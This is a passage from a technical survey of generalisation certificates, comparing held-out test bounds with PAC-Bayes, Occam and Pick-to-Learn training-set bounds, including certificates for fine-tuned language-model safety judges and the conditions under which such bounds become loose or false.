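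The binomial test bound gave the lowest certificates, with 40% of the examples used for training and 60% for testing. But at that split, the classifiers from the held-out method had roughly twice the risk of the PAC-Bayes ones. A user who needs good predictions more than a low certificate to show others would therefore choose PAC-Bayes here.

PAC-Bayes beat the Chernoff test bound, which is looser than the binomial bound because it replaces the binomial tail with kl(r‖R) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n. The gap between these two test bounds is large for small samples. With one error on 18 test examples and δ = 10%, the binomial bound is 19.9% and the Chernoff bound is 24.4%. If the PAC-Bayes posterior equals the prior, the KL term is zero and the kl form of the PAC-Bayes theorem should also amount to a test on 18 examples, but it gives 34.7% because of the extra ln(2√N).

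Other versions of the theorem replace kl with another convex function of the two error rates. Foong and colleagues proved that no such version can be lower, on average over data sets, than the kl bound without the ln(2√N) term. In their experiments, Catoni's version and a function they learned numerically both came very close to this limit. When the posterior equals the prior, bounds of this kind can at best reduce to the Chernoff bound, so matching the binomial tail would need a different proof. It is still an open question whether the kl bound is always valid without the ln(2√N) term.

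The experiment's results may not carry over to problems with more than one input, and few users have tens of thousands of related data sets for tuning. Foong and colleagues also chose the best split without correcting for that choice, because they only wanted to compare the bounds fairly.

### Final models trained on all the data

The risk bound from a held-out test does not cover a model retrained afterwards on all the labelled data. Kääriäinen and Langford (2005), in *A Comparison of Tight Generalization Error Bounds*, use unlabelled examples to extend the bound to this retrained model.

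Their method trains k models, each on part of the labelled data, and tests each on the rest. A binomial bound at δ/2k limits the risk of each model, and the average of these bounds limits the risk of a randomised classifier that picks one of the k models at random for each input. The final model is trained on all the labelled data, and its disagreement with the randomised classifier is measured on the unlabelled examples. Adding a binomial bound on this disagreement to the averaged bound gives a risk bound for the final model. Bazinet and colleagues used the same inequality in 2026 to certify a network through a surrogate.

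There are several ways to choose the parts. One can hold out 10% once, run ten-fold cross-validation, or use bagging, which draws a sample of the original size with replacement and leaves out about 37% of the examples each time. In progressive validation, the learner predicts each new batch of examples before training on it. Kääriäinen and Langford tried all of these on 29 combinations of a data set and a learning algorithm, at δ = 1%. Three of the results, in percent:

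| Data and learner | One 10% test set: error / bound | Bagging: error / bound | Final model: error | Final model: lowest bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting records, decision tree | 4.55 / 22.99 | 2.05 / 13.95 | 2.27 | 32.26 |
| DNA sequences, support vector machine | 5.45 / 7.98 | 5.02 / 6.86 | 4.64 | 11.19 |
| Ten digits, support vector machine | 1.72 / 2.09 | 1.99 / 2.28 | 1.65 | 2.84 |

Bagging gave the lowest bound for a randomised classifier in 21 of the 29 cases, because it tests each model on more than a third of the data. It rarely gave the lowest error, because each model learns from fewer distinct examples. The final models were usually among the most accurate, but their bounds were higher because they include the disagreement. On the voting records, the final model misclassified about 2% of new examples, but its lowest bound was 32%.

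The comparison also included a PAC-Bayes bound for linear classifiers, with a prior that used no data. It applied in eight cases, and in all eight its randomised classifier had the highest error of the five methods. On a set of credit applications, its certificate was 42.2%, compared with 23.3% for bagging. PAC-Bayes methods have improved a great deal since 2005, mostly through better priors.

Kääriäinen and Langford found no bound that was best for both accuracy and confidence. If confidence matters most, they recommend a large test set or bagging. If accuracy matters most and unlabelled examples are available, they recommend the certificate for the final model.

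### Certificates for language-model judges

A language-model judge reads a prompt and another model's response and decides whether they are safe. Labelled examples for training these judges are often scarce, so a certificate that needs no held-out data would be useful. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), Tom Lamb, Philip Torr and Tim Rudner derive such certificates from short descriptions.

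They fine-tune each of five published safety judges, from the Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard families and with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, on four sets of labelled examples. As in the work of Zhu and colleagues on reinforcement learning, the original model is part of the decoder, so only the update has to be described. They use all the labelled examples both to train the update and to compute the bound.

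#### Adaptors of a few dozen bits

Lamb and colleagues compared five kinds of update, or adaptor, listed here from longest to shortest:

- Ordinary LoRA had descriptions of 0.8 to 28 million bits on the largest data set.
- LoRA-XS factorises each weight matrix, keeps the factors fixed and trains only a small square matrix between them, with 4 or 16 entries. With 4 entries, the update to a judge with one billion weights took about 2,600 bits.
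- TinyLoRA, which Zhu and colleagues also used, here trains only one to four numbers per weight matrix. With a single number, the update took about 1,700 bits.
- Tied TinyLoRA uses the same trained numbers for all the weight matrices in a layer of the network.
- LoRA-GT, their own version, also shares a single rounding scale among all the layers.

Rounding to 2 bits turns each trained number into −1, 0 or 1 times a scale, and each scale takes 16 bits to store. In a judge with 32 layers and one trained number per layer, the numbers take 64 bits. Giving each layer its own scale adds 512 bits, for a total of 576. Sharing one scale across all layers reduces the total to 80 bits.

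Rounding this coarsely can harm the judge, so Lamb and colleagues search for the scale that does the least damage, even if that scale cuts off the largest numbers. At 2 bits, rounding with this scale raised the average training loss by 0.065, compared with 0.125 for the smallest scale that cuts nothing off. At 4 bits the increase was 0.004. The final file goes through a standard compression program, and a one-bit flag records whether the compressed or the uncompressed version is shorter.

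Egida contains 792 labelled responses to attempts at breaking a model's safety rules. An 80-bit adaptor trained on it needs perhaps 25 more bits to encode the random seed, the length of the file and the choice of settings. The 105 bits equal about 73 nats, and the δ term adds about 7, so the penalty is about 0.1 nats per example. For a judge with a training error of 15%, the bound on the true error is then about 35%. With the 300,567 examples of BeaverTails, the largest data set, the bound for the same adaptor would be less than one percentage point above the training error.

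#### The certificates

The table gives the range over the five judges at δ = 5%. Lamb and colleagues chose the settings of LoRA-XS and LoRA-GT for the lowest certificate and charged for the choice:

| Data set | Labelled examples | LoRA: test error | LoRA-XS: certificate | LoRA-GT: test error | LoRA-GT: certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 96.1–99.6% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
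| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 88.5–96.5% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 31.5–39.7% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 21.3–24.3% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

LoRA-GT had the lowest certificate for every judge and data set, while the certificates for ordinary LoRA were vacuous everywhere. The LoRA-GT certificates were close to the test errors on BeaverTails and about twice the test errors on the two small data sets.

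The judges with low certificates are less accurate. On Egida, the LoRA-GT judges made 1.3 to 2 times as many errors as the LoRA judges, though these ratios are rough because the test set has only 196 examples. Most of the difference existed before rounding, because the LoRA-GT adaptor has so few trainable parameters.

Lamb and colleagues also certify the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the judge's stated probability and the correct answer of 0 or 1. On Egida, the lowest of these certificates lie between 0.307 and 0.337. A judge that always states a probability of 50% scores 0.25, so these certificates do not show that the judges do better. On the two large data sets, all five certificates are below 0.25.

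#### Compared with a held-out test

Lamb and colleagues held out between 0.1% and 50% of the training data and computed a Chernoff-type bound from the held-out part. The PAC-Bayes certificates were lower than these bounds when the researchers held out very little, by up to 27 points on Egida. The held-out bounds became lower once they held out around 10% of the data on the two small data sets and 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two stayed within three points of each other.

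Ten percent of Egida is only 79 examples. If a judge errs on 13 of them, the Chernoff bound is 28% and the sharper binomial bound is 25%, compared with 36 to 40% for the LoRA-GT certificates.

A held-out test also gives a certificate for ordinary LoRA. If a LoRA judge trained on 80% of Egida made 16 errors on the other 158 examples, which is close to the error rate in the table, its certificate would be 15.0%. That is lower than the measured test error of four of the five LoRA-GT judges.

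In another experiment, they chose among nine LoRA-GT settings for the smallest Llama Guard model. One rule took the setting with the lowest PAC-Bayes certificate. The other trained on 90% of the data and took the setting with the lowest error on the remaining 10%. They computed a PAC-Bayes certificate for both choices and found that the first rule always gave the lower one. But a user with a validation set would compute a held-out bound instead. The last column estimates it with the binomial formula at δ/9, on the assumption that the validation error equals the test error:

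| Data set | Chosen by certificate: test error | Its certificate | Chosen by validation: test error | Its PAC-Bayes certificate | Its held-out bound (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 20.4% | 39.4% | 16.8% | 56.8% | 29.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 16.4% | 29.7% | 17.0% | 36.6% | 26.9% |
| Aegis | 28.7% | 31.6% | 28.4% | 32.6% | 30.6% |
| BeaverTails | 21.3% | 22.6% | 21.5% | 22.7% | 22.1% |

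The held-out bound is the lowest in every row, and average test error is also slightly lower with the validation set, at 20.9% compared with 21.7%. These results do not support using PAC-Bayes certificates to save labelled data, even with 792 examples.

Lamb and colleagues argue, as Dziugaite and colleagues did, that a held-out bound does not explain why a model generalises. Two adaptors with the same held-out errors get the same bound, even if one is a thousand times longer. This limitation is a reason to study the PAC-Bayes certificates, but not to prefer them to held-out bounds as guarantees.

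*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses held-out data. It divides the labelled data into three parts, for generating candidate prompts, for choosing and certifying one of them, and for a final evaluation. The certificate is a binomial bound on missed attacks, computed from the malicious examples alone. Lamb and colleagues' certificates bound the overall error rate, so a judge with a low certificate could still miss a large fraction of attacks if attacks are rare. Bounding missed attacks separately takes more data, because harmless examples don't count towards the bound.

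### Choosing among several settings

Most projects try several learning rates, architectures or adaptors. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, advises keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. A project that uses certificates to choose among H settings has to compute each one with failure probability δ/H, whether from the training data or from a shared validation set. The correction is smaller when the bound is computed from more examples.

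Suppose there are 1,000 labelled examples and δ = 5%. One user runs Pick-to-Learn on all of them with each setting, and the best run has complexity k = 10. Another user trains on 700 examples and tests each setting on the same 300, and the best model makes three errors. Both have an observed rate of 1%:

| Settings tried | Pick-to-Learn on 1,000 examples | Shared validation set of 300 |
|---|---|---|
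| 1 | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.6% |

Going from one setting to 100 loosens the bound by 0.8 points with the training-set certificates and by two points with the validation set. With description lengths, choosing among H settings adds log₂ H bits, rounded up, or seven bits for 100 settings. That is a small addition to an adaptor of several thousand bits, but not to one of 80 bits.

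The second user can avoid the correction by using 150 of the 300 examples to choose the setting and the other 150 to test the winner. The bound is then 3.1% if the winner makes one error in the test and 4.1% if it makes two, regardless of the number of settings. This works better than the shared validation set when H is large. It also allows choices that depend on earlier scores, which a fixed list of H settings does not cover.

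The setting with the lowest certificate may not have the lowest risk. On Egida, choosing the judge with the lowest certificate gave a test error of 20.4%, although another of the nine judges had an error of 15.3%. Complexity bounds favour simple models, and with few examples this preference can outweigh a real difference in accuracy. Selecting by certificate with Pick-to-Learn also takes H runs of a slow procedure.

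### When to hold data out

Langford concluded in his 2005 tutorial that researchers should report results with the test set bound, and that training-set bounds can sometimes be used to design learning algorithms. Later experiments mostly support his conclusions. The binomial test bound gave the lowest certificates in the studies of very small data sets, and it also did better in the estimates above for language-model judges.

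Campi and Garatti argue that saving data for testing "seems inappropriate" when the data are scarce or costly. Under their conditions, a risk bound from the training examples is only slightly higher than one from the same number of fresh examples. For instance, a complexity of 100 in 1,000 training examples gives a bound of 13.2%, while 100 errors in 1,000 fresh examples give 11.7%. Someone who has only 1,000 examples would have to use them all for testing to get the second bound, leaving none for training.

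The argument is strongest if the selection changes only when the model errs, as with convex hulls. A network trained by Pick-to-Learn does not meet this condition, and on the digits the unneeded picks made the result about two points worse. The argument also requires a learner with low complexity. Bounds that hold for a whole model class are much weaker. In a simulation in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026), a bound based on the VC dimension did not show that a classifier was better than chance until the sample reached 5,000 examples, the largest size in the study.

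The main argument for training-set bounds is therefore that they can allow a better model. With 1,000 digits, Pick-to-Learn produced a model as good as one trained on all the data, and its risk bound was about the same as that from a held-out test corrected for its search. With tens of thousands of examples, training-set bounds offer little advantage, because a test set of 3,000 with 30 errors already gives a bound of 1.4%, and most models are hardly worse when trained on 57,000 examples instead of 60,000.

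A user can also combine the two methods by running Pick-to-Learn on most of the data, testing the result on the rest, computing each bound at δ/2 and reporting the lower one. By the union bound, the reported bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

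## Where the bounds become loose

A certificate is loose when it is far above the model's true risk. If the labels come from coin flips, every model has a risk of 50%, so a certificate of 52% is high but accurate. For a model with a risk of 3%, the same certificate is true but loose, and of little use. A certificate of 3% for a model with a risk of 50% is false. This can happen in up to a fraction δ of samples even when all the assumptions hold, and in every sample if the data or the prior break one of them. A larger sample or a sharper proof can often lower a loose certificate, but lowering an accurate one requires a better model or cleaner labels.

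### Paying for models that training never returns

Capacity bounds are looser because they account for models that the training procedure would never return. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed how much this matters for neural networks when they found that deep networks used in practice can easily fit random data, as *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) recounts.

Suppose a network trained on photographs with ten equally common labels makes no training errors, and still makes none when retrained on the same photographs with random labels. With random labels, its risk is 90%. A bound that depends only on the architecture, N and the training error has the same value in both cases. It must be at least 90% to be valid for the random labels, so it is at least 90% for the real labels too, even if the network trained on them misclassifies only 5% of new photographs.

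Penalties that depend on the trained weights can differ between the two cases, as the KL divergence did in Dziugaite and Roy's experiment with random labels. But Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found another flaw in some of these penalties by varying the amount of data. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits, one example at a time, until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10.

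As the number of training examples N grew, the test error fell roughly as 1/N^0.43. The distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as N^0.4, and the product of the layers' spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to N. The norm-based bounds, including the one by Bartlett and colleagues, therefore grew at least as fast as N^0.68. At these rates, sixteen times as much data divides the test error by about 3.3 and multiplies the bounds by at least 6.6. The bounds scaled better with N when the networks trained on larger batches.

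#### A good model with a vacuous uniform bound

One remedy is to apply uniform convergence only to the models that training returns. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a problem in which the resulting bound is still loose, although all of those models have a risk close to zero.

Each label is +1 or −1. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which determine the label, and D noise coordinates, which are Gaussian, unrelated to the label, and have an average total squared length of 32. A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and adds to them each of the N training inputs multiplied by its label. It classifies a new example correctly when its score multiplied by the correct label is positive. The signal contributes 4 to this product, and the noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of 32√(N/D). If D is 1,024 times N, that standard deviation is 1, and the classifier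 errs on about 0.003% of new examples.

The score on a training example is about 4 + 32 = 36, because the weights contain that example's noise, which adds its squared length of 32. If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and keep the signals and labels, the scores become about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier is wrong on every example of the reversed data set. Yet the reversed data set is as probable as the original, since Gaussian noise is symmetric.

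A uniform convergence bound can exclude a fraction δ of all possible data sets, but it must exclude the same ones for every model. If δ is at most 1/4, the chance that a data set or its reversed version is excluded is at most 1/2, so there is at least one data set for which neither is excluded. The classifier learned from that data set has almost no risk but misclassifies all of the reversed data, so the uniform margin must be almost 100 percentage points. A held-out test set would easily show that the same classifier has low risk.

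Ordinary networks can show the same effect. Nagarajan and Kolter placed two classes on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and trained a network with 100,000 hidden units on N points, with N ranging from 4,000 to 65,000. The test error shrank like 1/√N. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified the entire new set, although it had the same distribution as the training set. They conjecture that large networks generally learn a boundary that is simple overall but has tiny fluctuations near the training points that hardly affect the risk.

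#### The replies

Nagarajan and Kolter point out a gap in their argument. A certificate only has to show that the risk is not far above the training error, but on the reversed data the training error is far above the risk. Their result might therefore not apply to one-sided bounds. However, they say that making the existing techniques purely one-sided is not easy, and they prove that PAC-Bayes bounds also become nearly vacuous in their examples. Their result also does not cover training with explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights.

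Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019, *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*) replied that the learned model need not belong to a class with a small uniform margin, as long as it resembles a surrogate model that does. The gap between the learned model's risk and its training error is then the sum of the surrogate's gap, the difference between the two models' risks, and the difference between their training errors. Uniform convergence only has to control the surrogate's gap.

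For linear regression with more features than examples, the surrogate is the model that the same learner would return if the labels had no noise. For a problem modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's, the surrogate is built by discarding a few bits of information about the training data. The method explains why the learned model does well, but it gives no computable risk bound for the regression problem, because computing the noise-free surrogate requires the true coefficients.

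Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, instead require a small gap only for models with no training errors on the sample. The requirement therefore doesn't apply to the classifier on the reversed data set, where its training error is 100%. For linear regression with Gaussian inputs, they prove a limit on the squared error, on new data, of every model that fits the training data exactly and whose weight vector has length at most B. The limit is slightly above B² times the average squared length of an input, divided by N. Under suitable conditions, this shows that the error of the exact fit with the shortest weight vector approaches the best possible error as N grows, even though the model fits the noise in the labels.

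These results do not give usable certificates. The limit depends on the covariance of the inputs, which the user does not know, and the proof needs Gaussian data. The constant in the main theorem can be as large as 66, in which case the theorem applies at δ = 5% only with at least about 13,000 examples. With 13,000 examples, its correction term still doubles the limit.

We can certify the classifier of Nagarajan and Kolter in a more practical way. If we set its noise weights to zero, few parameters remain, and an ordinary capacity bound is useful for this simplified classifier. On fresh unlabelled inputs, we would find that the simplified and original classifiers almost always agree, and the disagreement inequality from the section on description lengths would then bound the risk of the original. In this example, uniform convergence cannot extend the bound to the original classifier from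 the training data alone.

### Certifying a larger event than an error

The preference bounds limit φ, the probability that a new example changes the selection. Every error changes the selection, so φ is at least as large as the risk and can be many times larger.

The preference bound can be loose when a support vector machine cannot separate the data. The selection must include every training example on the wrong side of the hyperplane and every example on the right side that lies too close to it. Suppose 300 of 1,000 examples are selected, 50 of them are training errors, and the risk is 5%. For k = 300 and δ = 5%, the preference bound is 34.8%. A held-out test with 50 errors in 1,000 fresh examples would give a bound of 6.3%.

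More data would barely lower this certificate. If the share of selected examples stays at 30%, the bound for 30,000 selected examples out of 100,000 is 30.6%. When k of N training examples are selected, no valid bound that depends only on k can be below k/N. The bound is accurate for the probability that a new example falls on the wrong side of the hyperplane or too close to it, which is about 30%, but most of those examples still get the right label. This is why the lower bound of Campi and Garatti does not cover support vector machines.

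Pick-to-Learn is conservative for the same reason. A new example changes its selection if the final model fails on it, or if in any round the current model does worse on it than on the example the loop picked. The early models are poor, so the loop picks many examples that the final model would have handled correctly without training on them. Each of these picks still adds 1/N to k/N.

In the experiment by Bazinet and colleagues on telling 4 from 9, the loop picked 2.23% of the data and the test error was 0.77%. Their certificate, which did not use preference, was 10.5%. For the roughly 11,800 fours and nines in the MNIST training set, the preference bound at δ = 1% would be about 2.8%, which is about 2 points above the test error. About half a point of that gap comes from the finite sample, and the other 1.5 points come from picks that the final model did not need.

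Making fewer unnecessary picks, for example with a better initial model or a better ranking, is a more promising way to lower such certificates than sharpening the inequality for φ. A sharper inequality would not remove those 1.5 points, and Paccagnan and Tirlea proved that no sharper inequality holds for all rules with the preference property.

### Noisy labels

Suppose each label is wrong with probability 10%, independently of everything else. A model with risk c against the true labels then has risk 10% + 0.8c against the noisy ones, because it disagrees with a noisy label when exactly one of the two is wrong. Even a perfect model appears to err on 10% of new examples.

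Label noise raises the complexity k. For example, a rule with the preference property might keep one example out of 1,000 and return the perfect model. Without noise, k is 1 and the bound at δ = 5% is 0.68%. With 10% label noise, the model disagrees with about 100 training labels, so k is about 101 and the bound is 13.3%. This bound is high but accurate, since the model's risk against noisy labels is 10%. A user who knows the noise rate can use the formula above to convert the bound into a limit on c of (13.3 − 10)/0.8 = 4.1%. That limit may be false if the true noise rate is lower than assumed.

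The bound can be far above the true risk when the learner fits wrong labels. Suppose the nearest-neighbour rule copies a wrong label 10% of the time. Where the true label is the same throughout a neighbourhood, the rule disagrees with a new noisy label in 18% of cases (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Its training error is zero, but every example can affect its predictions, so treating the whole sample as the selection gives k/N = 100%. Here noise both makes the model worse and loosens the bound.

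PAC-Bayes training can itself produce a model with high risk. Even when a risk of 10% is available near the prior, the rule that Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro studied has a worst-case risk of about 28% when λ, the weight of the KL term, is 1. The worst-case risk is about 48% at λ = 0.5 and approaches 100% as λ goes to zero. If λ grows faster than N, the posterior stays near the prior and the risk can approach 50%. A high certificate in these cases may reflect the model's high risk rather than a loose bound.

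#### What noise costs without preference

Hanneke and Kontorovich (2018), in *A New Lower Bound for Agnostic Learning with Sample Compression Schemes*, proved that noise raises the worst-case risk more for general compression schemes than for model classes of the same size. For a class of VC dimension k, the worst-case excess over the best model's risk shrinks like √(k/N). For compression sets of k examples, it shrinks like √(k ln(N/k)/N), and a better analysis cannot remove the logarithm.

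The construction encodes labels in the positions of the examples it keeps. The inputs come in k blocks of m points, and the scheme keeps one example per block. The reconstruction function ignores that example's label, writes its position in the block as a binary number, and uses each bit as the label for one group of inputs. With 1,024 points per block, one kept example sets ten labels, so ten kept examples can specify any of 2¹⁰⁰ labellings. The true labels in each group favour one value only slightly, and the learner has to find out which one from noisy data.

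Such a scheme lacks preference, because removing discarded examples can change which examples it keeps. The discarded examples are the evidence for which pattern fits best. Campi and Garatti show that preference allows faster rates than this lower bound permits. If k grows like √N and N is a million, the lower bound is of order 8 percentage points, leaving out constants. With preference, the excess over the training error is k/N plus a term of order √(ln N/N), or about half a percentage point in total.

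But on noisy data, a scheme with preference cannot both select few examples and always match the lowest training error in a rich class. If it did so in a class of VC dimension d, the risk bound would put its excess risk below the known lower bound for learning such classes. Campi and Garatti conclude that when d grows faster than ln N, a scheme that always matches the lowest training error must select at least on the order of √(dN) examples, not counting the errors.

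### Limits that hold for every formula

Researchers have proposed dozens of complexity measures for neural networks, and several large experiments have compared them. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained over 10,000 convolutional networks and tested more than 40 measures, some of which looked promising while others failed. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) evaluated 24 measures in many experimental settings without averaging the results across settings. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but each of the 24 always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one setting.

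*Position* (2025) argued that many of these measures are fragile. Its instability score is above 0.5 for the standard PAC-Bayes measure and about 0.1 for one that takes the size of the weights into account. The number of parameters has a score of 0, but it gives vacuous bounds for large networks.

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023), Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues prove that when the model class is too rich for the sample size, no bound is close to the risk for every learning algorithm and every distribution. They call a bound with this property uniformly tight.

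#### Bounds that ignore the algorithm

The theorem covers any formula whose only inputs are the model class, the training set and the learned model. When the VC dimension d is large and the sample has at most d/2 examples, every such formula differs from the risk by at least about 12.5 percentage points for some combinations of algorithm and distribution.

Suppose a model class can label d equally likely inputs in every possible way. A learner sees at most half of them and returns a model h with no training errors. If h is exactly right and the algorithm returns h whenever it fits the sample, the risk is 0. If instead the labels are random and the algorithm happened to choose h from all the models that fit, h is wrong on about half of the unseen inputs, so its risk is at least about 25%. A formula that uses only the training set and the model gives the same number in both cases, so it is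 off by at least about 12.5 points in one of them. This minimum error approaches 25 points when the sample is tiny compared with d.

An upper bound must be high enough to cover the bad case, so it is loose in the good one. The good case is artificial because its algorithm sticks to one model, but Gastpar and colleagues show that the problem is widespread. Any formula that is accurate for these simple algorithms fails on about half of the combinations of a labelling and an algorithm that fits the training data.

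#### Bounds that use the algorithm

Using knowledge of the algorithm can tighten a bound, but the bound may still be loose. Gastpar and colleagues prove that, in the same rich setting, if an algorithm learns some part of the class well enough, no bound for it is tight for every distribution. Their main example is the parity problem that Langford used, in which the label depends on whether an odd number of certain input bits are 1. Any wrong parity rule errs on exactly half of all inputs.

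Suppose there are 1,000 input bits and 100 examples. An algorithm prefers a set of 2¹⁰⁰ rules and returns one of them whenever one fits. If the true rule is in the set, the algorithm has a good chance of finding it, and the risk is then 0. If the true rule is outside the set, a wrong rule from the set may still fit all 100 examples, and the risk is then 50%. Any single estimate is at least 25 points off in one of these two cases. For algorithms of this kind, Gastpar and colleagues prove that every estimate is at least 25 points off with a probability of at least 14%, for some choice of the true rule. In a similar problem with 11 labels, the estimate is at least 45 points off with a probability above 40%.

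A modest restriction on the algorithm can avoid this. If the algorithm can choose from only 2⁸⁰ rules, the chance that any wrong one fits all 100 examples is at most 2⁸⁰/2¹⁰⁰, about one in a million. A rule that fits them all is then almost certainly right, but the algorithm can no longer learn most of the rules in the larger set.

#### What stays possible

The theorems do not invalidate any bound, and they do not rule out a tight one for a particular algorithm and distribution. They also do not apply to a linear classifier on 10 features with 1,000 examples, because the sample is much larger than the VC dimension. Livni and Moran's result, by contrast, shows that the PAC-Bayes theorem can fail even for thresholds, whose VC dimension is 1.

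This limit on tightness does not apply to a held-out test, which uses examples beyond the training set. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a bound for very large models state the distributions for which it is tight, or assume something that limits what the algorithm can learn. They also acknowledge the objection that uniform tightness may not matter, because a user can check whether a bound is tight for the model at hand.

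### When the certificate does not hold

A loose bound is still true, but a bound may be false if the data or the prior violates one of its assumptions, and the calculation won't reveal the violation. Some of these violations also invalidate a held-out test.

**Dependent examples can make the certificate far too low.** Suppose a data set has 1,000 scans, ten nearly identical ones from each of 100 patients, and the scans contain no information about the diagnosis, which is equally likely to be yes or no. A network can still memorise each patient's diagnosis. If Pick-to-Learn picks one scan per patient, the network also classifies the other nine correctly, so the number of picked scans is k = 100 and the certificate is 13.2%, although the risk for a new patient is 50%.

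A held-out test that splits the scans at random does even worse. If the user trains on 700 scans and tests on the other 300, almost every test patient also appears in the training set. The network makes no test errors, so the binomial bound is 0.99%. The remedy for both methods is to treat each patient as one example. Holding out whole patients reveals an error rate near 50%. For Pick-to-Learn, k and N are then both 100 and the bound is 100%, which is valid but vacuous.

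Dependence between scans breaks one step of the proof by Paccagnan and Tirlea. The symmetry step still holds, because it only requires every set of k examples to be equally likely to be the selection, and shuffling the scans ensures that. But the proof also needs the next example to leave the selection unchanged with probability 1 − φ, where φ is defined for a fresh draw. Another scan of a patient already in the selection leaves it unchanged far more often than that.

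A certificate applies only to the distribution that produced the training sample. If 5% of new examples come from another source, about which nothing is known, a certificate of 2.2% guarantees only that the risk is at most 0.95 × 2.2% + 5% = 7.1%. If all of them do, it guarantees nothing. A held-out test on the old data has the same limitation, but it is easier to replace, because the user can label a few hundred examples from the new source and test the finished model on them. A new training-set certificate requires training again on data from that source.

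The code in an Occam bound, the prior in a PAC-Bayes bound and the initial model in Pick-to-Learn must not depend on the training sample. Suppose a pretrained network has memorised the labels of all 1,000 training examples, and the labels are random. If Pick-to-Learn starts from this network, it selects no examples because the network already fits them all. The resulting risk bound is 0.45%, although the true risk is 50%.

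A held-out test remains valid if pretraining included only the training examples. It is no longer valid if pretraining also included the test examples, as can happen when both sets were on the same web page. Data collected after pretraining ended avoid the problem, both for held-out tests and for bounds computed from the training data.

| What goes wrong | Training-set certificate | Held-out test |
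|---|---|---|
| Examples come in dependent groups | may be false | may be false, unless the user holds out whole groups |
| New data come from another source | may be false | may be false, unless the test data come from that source |
| The pretrained model saw the training examples only | may be false | valid |
| The pretrained model saw the test examples too | may be false | may be false |
| The user chose the prior, code or ranking after looking at the training data | may be false | valid |

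Users who know which examples the pretrained model saw can leave them out of the count, which reduces N. For a held-out test, they only need an upper limit on how many examples leaked. If at most 10 of 1,000 test examples could have leaked, the user can count ten extra errors. With no observed errors, the bound at δ = 5% then rises from 0.30% to 1.7%, and it is valid regardless of which examples leaked.
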